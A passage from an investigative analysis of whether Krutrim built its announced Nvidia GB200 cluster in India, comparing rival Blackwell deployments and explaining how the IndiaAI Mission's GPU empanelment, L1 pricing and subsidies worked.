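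If Krutrim cancelled the cluster, lack of money is a better explanation than its change of strategy. Krutrim had found no new outside shareholders, and the borrowing that can be traced would have paid for only a few racks. Giving up on large models removed one use for the GPUs, but Krutrim gained another by becoming a cloud company, and a company that has already committed most of its capacity should want more.

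The same facts are consistent with Krutrim never having placed a firm order. It announced the cluster when Nvidia had reportedly sold out for most of 2025, and it never named a seller or a quantity. It may have announced early to reassure its staff. According to an Outlook Business feature, senior staff had begun to worry about cash in early 2025, and Aggarwal announced the Rs 2,000 crore on social media to calm them. The same announcement included the GB200 promise. But the magazine had earlier reported that the money was "already invested", and the loan that Aggarwal secured with his Ola Electric shares went to Krutrim's data-centre subsidiary, where one would expect hardware spending to appear.

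The public evidence isn't enough to choose between these last two explanations, partly because they overlap. A company can reserve racks with a supplier, announce them and never complete the purchase, and it could then describe the outcome either way. Something like this is perhaps the most likely explanation, but that is a guess. A purchase order, or a statement from Nvidia or Lenovo, would settle the question.

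### Whether anyone else was first

Several companies in India have launched or ordered Blackwell hardware since Krutrim's announcement, but most of it is a different kind from the GB200. The usual Blackwell server, the HGX B200, has eight GPUs and Intel or AMD processors. Its GPUs are closely related to those in a GB200, but the fast NVLink connection joins only the eight in the server, compared with 72 in an NVL72 rack. A model with 700 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill nearly all of the server's GPU memory, leaving almost none for running it. The operator would have to compress the model or split it between servers over a slower network, whereas a single NVL72 could hold it easily.

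A company can therefore be first in India with Blackwell without being first with the GB200. But every GB200 contains Blackwell GPUs, so any company running a GB200 cluster is also running Blackwell. On 29 August 2025, the Mumbai startup Novacore Innovations announced India's first GPU cloud running on Blackwell servers, in a press release carried by The Tribune as *Novacore Innovations Becomes India's First GPU Cloud to Deploy NVIDIA Blackwell Servers* (2025). If Krutrim had opened a GB200 cluster to customers in March, Novacore would have been five months too late. Krutrim seems not to have objected. Novacore's claim and Krutrim's apparent silence are only weak evidence that no such cluster had opened, because startups do not always check such claims and rivals do not always correct them.

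E2E Networks has also put a B200 cluster into operation. The company's *E2E goes live with next-generation NVIDIA B200 cluster* specifies HGX B200 systems joined by InfiniBand, so these are also eight-GPU servers. In February 2026, Puri described E2E as still building a cluster of this type in Chennai. If it is the same cluster, it went live at least 11 months after Krutrim's deadline.

Yotta already had the machine Krutrim needed to beat, and that month it announced a much larger one. Yotta (2026) planned to have 20,736 B300 GPUs, a newer version of Blackwell, running by August 2026 at a total cost of more than $2 billion. These GPUs would also come in HGX systems. There seems to be no public confirmation that the cluster is live, so Yotta's promise deserves the same caution as Krutrim's, although Yotta did disclose the number of GPUs, the site and the cost.

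Yotta's budget works out at about $96,000 per GPU. At that rate, Krutrim could have bought roughly 2,400 GPUs with $230 million. That is 33 racks' worth, slightly fewer than the 36 it would have needed to match Shakti Cloud's peak speed on the TOP500 list. The comparison is rough because the B300 is a newer chip and Yotta's budget may have included other costs.

The standard for "largest" has risen too. In August 2026 a subsidiary of the engineering group Larsen & Toubro won an order to build what it called India's largest single AI cluster, with B300 GPUs, for an American cloud company. Business Standard's *Larsen & Toubro to build India's largest NVIDIA B300 AI Factory* (2026) put the value at Rs 10,000 crore to Rs 15,000 crore. Even the lower figure equals the total Krutrim had hoped to invest across its businesses. In November the group announced another deal for B300s at its Chennai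 site, according to India Blooms' *L&T makes big AI push! Vyoma.AI to deploy NVIDIA's powerful B300 GPUs* (2026).

Netweb, a server maker, has come closer to Krutrim's original claim. The systems it launched in February 2026 use GB200 hardware, but in the four-GPU NVL4 format. A customer who switched one on could fairly claim to have a GB200 in India, though not a large cluster. The launch does not show that any customer has done so.

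Cyfuture AI, an Indian cloud company, goes further, and its *NVIDIA GB200 GPU Server* advertises access to anything from a single GB200 module to a full rack of 72 GPUs. The offer doesn't prove that Cyfuture AI has a rack running in India, and no company appears to have publicly confirmed a working GB200 NVL72 anywhere in the country. The claim to India's first GB200 cluster may therefore still be open, but it is losing its appeal. In August 2026 Yotta was preparing to order 45,000 GPUs from the GB200's successor, the GB300, and 50,000 from the generation after that, Vera Rubin, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026).

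## How the plan related to the IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's main AI programme, and its largest part gives researchers and startups cheaper access to GPUs. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about Rs 10,372 crore over five years. Of this, Rs 4,563 crore is for computing power, according to a 2025 ministry reply to the Rajya Sabha, parliament's upper house. On 30 January 2025, the government named the first ten companies to qualify as suppliers and invited proposals for Indian AI models. Krutrim announced its GB200 cluster five days later.

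There is no public evidence that the cluster was part of the IndiaAI Mission. A company can take part by supplying GPU time, renting it at a subsidised price, or winning support to build a model. Krutrim is not a known supplier, and no report seems to mention it renting subsidised GPUs. It reportedly applied for support to build a model, but it is not among the companies the government is known to have chosen.

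### How the Mission pays for GPUs

Most of the GPUs in the programme belong to private companies, which MeitY, the ministry in charge of the Mission, approves as suppliers in a process called empanelment. Approval lasts 36 months and can run for another 12. Each company bids an hourly price for every type of chip it offers. The lowest bid for a type is the L1 price, and other bidders can supply that type only if they agree to match it, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

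Researchers, students, startups, small businesses and government bodies can then apply for GPU time. IndiaAI, the government unit that runs the Mission, automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, which is about 26 days on a server with eight GPUs. Larger requests go to a committee. The Mission pays up to 40% of the cost. If the L1 price for an H100 is Rs 153 an hour, a user who gets the full 40% pays about Rs 92.

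A supplier therefore earns nothing until somebody rents its GPUs, which favours companies that already have them. In the first round, bidders had already installed 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs they offered, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). Companies can also bid with hardware they have only ordered, but they have to finance it themselves. Cyfuture, for example, had ordered 1,184 GPUs when it bid in the second round, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission: All 7 Shortlisted Companies Clear Technical Round*.

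The Mission's prices might have been high enough to support a cluster like Krutrim's. In the earlier example of 57 racks bought entirely with debt, Krutrim would have owed about Rs 195 per GPU-hour in the first year. The Mission has no L1 price for the GB200, but Yotta set the L1 price for the closely related B200 at Rs 308 an hour for one-month rentals in May 2025, according to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a government press release. At that price, Krutrim could have covered its debt by keeping 63% of its GPUs rented out, before paying for electricity and staff. But approval as a supplier did not guarantee it any customers.

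The government has since changed the terms. An official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that in the latest round the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. A company could probably borrow against such an order, but the article appeared in October 2026, 19 months after Krutrim's cluster was due.

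### Krutrim and the bidding rounds

Krutrim did not bid in the first round, at least under its own name, although its cloud service had been open since May 2024. More than 50 companies attended a meeting for potential bidders that August, and 19 submitted bids by the November deadline. Krutrim is not on the full list of bidders that MeitY published.

Krutrim may have been large enough to take part in the IndiaAI Mission. Every company on IndiaAI's list of suppliers offers at least 1,000 chips, and seven of the 14 offer between 1,000 and 1,080, which suggests that 1,000 was the minimum. Krutrim now advertises clusters of more than 1,000 GPUs, but it is unclear how many it had in late 2024.

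Krutrim showed more interest in the second round. It attended a meeting for potential bidders on 26 March 2025, just before its own GB200 deadline, according to Inc42's *Google, Other Tech Majors Express Interest In India’s AI Compute Infrastructure*, which cites The Economic Times. This is weak evidence that it planned to bid, because the article lists 21 companies at the meeting, including Salesforce and Deloitte, and says some might not apply. Krutrim was not among the seven companies the government shortlisted in May, and no public record shows whether it bid.

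The third round brought in about 3,850 more chips but no new suppliers, IndiaAI's chief executive said in Telecom Live's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*. Nine companies reached the technical stage of the fourth round, including three that had not been suppliers before (Paradigmit, RackBank and UrsaCompute). The programme was therefore still open to newcomers, but Krutrim was not one of the nine.

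Two small uncertainties remain. A supplier can resell capacity from another company's cloud, as Ishan Infotech and Sify do with Google's, and IndiaAI's list may not name every such partner. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government also told parliament in August 2026 that it had 15 suppliers, but it didn't name the fifteenth, which is more likely to be one of the newcomers from the fourth round than Krutrim. In any case, the list of 14 suppliers includes no GB200s. Its only Blackwell GPUs are 8,192 B200s, all from Yotta.

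Some of the Mission's suppliers are also Indian companies that Nvidia promotes. Nvidia named four such companies in October 2024. Three of them, Yotta, Tata Communications and E2E Networks, became suppliers, and the fourth, Netweb, was at the same March 2025 meeting as Krutrim. Nvidia did not name Krutrim in October 2024 or in its February 2026 survey of Indian partners.

### Whether Krutrim could have matched the price

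Krutrim charges more for its H100s than the Mission's suppliers do. In October 2026, it listed a set of eight at Rs 1,700 an hour. The closest match in the Mission is probably a set of eight H100 SXMs, the version built for large AI servers. E2E set the L1 price for this set at Rs 1,360 in January 2025, and Cyfuture lowered it in May to Rs 1,224, 28% less than Krutrim's price. For a one-year rental, Krutrim charged Rs 173 per GPU-hour, a third more than the January 2025 L1 price of Rs 130.

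This comparison is imperfect because the prices are more than a year apart and the packages may include different amounts of storage and general-purpose computing. The price also depends heavily on the version of the chip. For eight H100s on PCIe cards, which plug into ordinary servers, the L1 price in May 2025 was Rs 2,008, more than Krutrim charges. Krutrim's Rs 1,700 was also low compared with the wider market. It comes to about Rs 213 per GPU-hour, less than half the Rs 480 that MeitY gave as the market price for a single H100 SXM.

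The subsidy lowers prices more than the bidding does. An eligible startup that received the full 40% could rent Cyfuture's eight GPUs for about Rs 734 an hour, less than half of Krutrim's price. By staying outside the programme, Krutrim avoided having to cut its prices, but it also gave many Indian startups and researchers a good reason to rent from somebody else. It would have needed these customers to fill a much larger machine.

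### How well the approved suppliers delivered

The Mission counts GPUs that companies have agreed to supply, which may not yet be running. Its original target was 10,000. Bidders offered 18,693 in the first round, and by March 2025 they had agreed to supply 14,517 at L1 (lowest-bid) prices, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025). By the end of May, the number agreed in the first round had risen to 18,417 and the second round had added 15,916, for a total of 34,333.

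The official total reached 38,231 GPUs in March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). The government still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand" on Digital India's website in November. IndiaAI's own list adds up to 45,081 chips, probably because it includes later offers from existing suppliers. Some of these chips are not GPUs, including 5,548 Google Trillium processors.

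Installation took much longer than approval. By mid-2025, suppliers had installed just over 17,300 GPUs, about half of what they had promised. Yotta had installed nearly half of its allocation and NxtGen 51%, while Jio Platforms and CtrlS had installed none. Cyfuture, whose low bids had set many of the prices that others had to match, had installed 4%, though this may not have been a delay because the government had approved its bid only weeks earlier. First-round suppliers had until 7 August, six months after the government sent them letters of intent, whereas Krutrim gave itself less than eight weeks.

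Missing the March deadline would therefore not have made Krutrim unusual, even among companies with government approval. It is unusual in how little it disclosed afterwards. The Mission's suppliers had to report their progress, so it is possible to tell which were late and by how much, but Krutrim has published nothing comparable.

Approved suppliers also struggled to find customers. By August 2026, the government had approved 237 subsidised projects with a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, ANI reported. The full pool of 38,231 chips could provide that much in about ten days. The 9.3 million figure apparently leaves out the companies chosen to build models, since one of them, Sarvam, received almost twice as many hours. But an official quoted by Business Standard said, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government plans to let suppliers sell their capacity abroad until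 demand at home improves.

In 2026, bidders in the fourth round complained that rising costs and short contracts would make large investments hard to sustain. These companies were already in the programme or wanted to join it, so Krutrim may have had good commercial reasons to stay out. The complaints also make it less likely that joining would have rescued the GB200 plan. Under the old terms, Krutrim would have had to borrow for the hardware, accept a price set by others and hope that enough users applied.

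### Support for building a model

Krutrim reportedly sought the Mission's help with its models and was among the applicants when the government had received 67 proposals in early 2025, according to Inc42's *Govt Receives 67 Proposals For Building AI Foundational Model*, which cites The Indian Express. On 26 April the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, to build a 120-billion-parameter model. It added Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI in May. Eight more followed later that year, including the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. Krutrim was not among the 12 chosen.

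The government seems never to have explained why. The closest thing to a reason appears in Rediff's *Big Tech May Miss Out on IndiaAI Mission Support* (2025), where unnamed officials said in June that large IT companies and well-funded AI companies could get GPUs without taxpayers' money. They did not mention Krutrim, but it had a billion-dollar valuation and had just announced an investment of Rs 2,000 crore. If the officials took that announcement at face value, it may have hurt Krutrim's application while the company was struggling to raise money.

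The government later chose Tech Mahindra, which weakens this explanation because it shows that the government did not apply the principle consistently. Rejection was also the normal outcome, with 12 selections from the 506 proposals the Mission had received by the end of April 2025, or about one in 42. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals. ANI's report does not name most of them, but Krutrim is unlikely to be one of the additions because it had paused its large language models by May.

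Companies chosen to build models under the IndiaAI Mission reportedly pay nothing for their GPU time, while other users pay at least 60% of the cost, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. The government said in PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) that Sarvam's support came to Rs 246.72 crore. Krutrim borrowed almost exactly the same amount, at about 15% interest, against Aggarwal's shares in Ola Electric.

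Sarvam probably received nearly all of this as GPU time. Rediff reported that Sarvam was allocated 4,000 GPUs for six months, or about 17.5 million GPU-hours. At the January 2025 L1 price of Rs 139 an hour for a six-month H100 rental, that would cost Rs 244 crore. Yotta supplied the GPUs, so the subsidy helped Sarvam train its model and gave Yotta a large customer. On the same terms, Krutrim could have trained a model without first building a cluster, but the money for the GPUs would have gone to an approved supplier, quite possibly Yotta, rather than towards Krutrim's own GB200s.

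Krutrim could also have applied for ordinary subsidised GPU time, which is open to startups. Any allocation should appear in IndiaAI's public register, *Number of Our Users*, which has columns for each applicant's organisation, GPUs, supplier and subsidy. An entry would show that Krutrim had used another company's machines, but not whether it had a GB200 cluster of its own.
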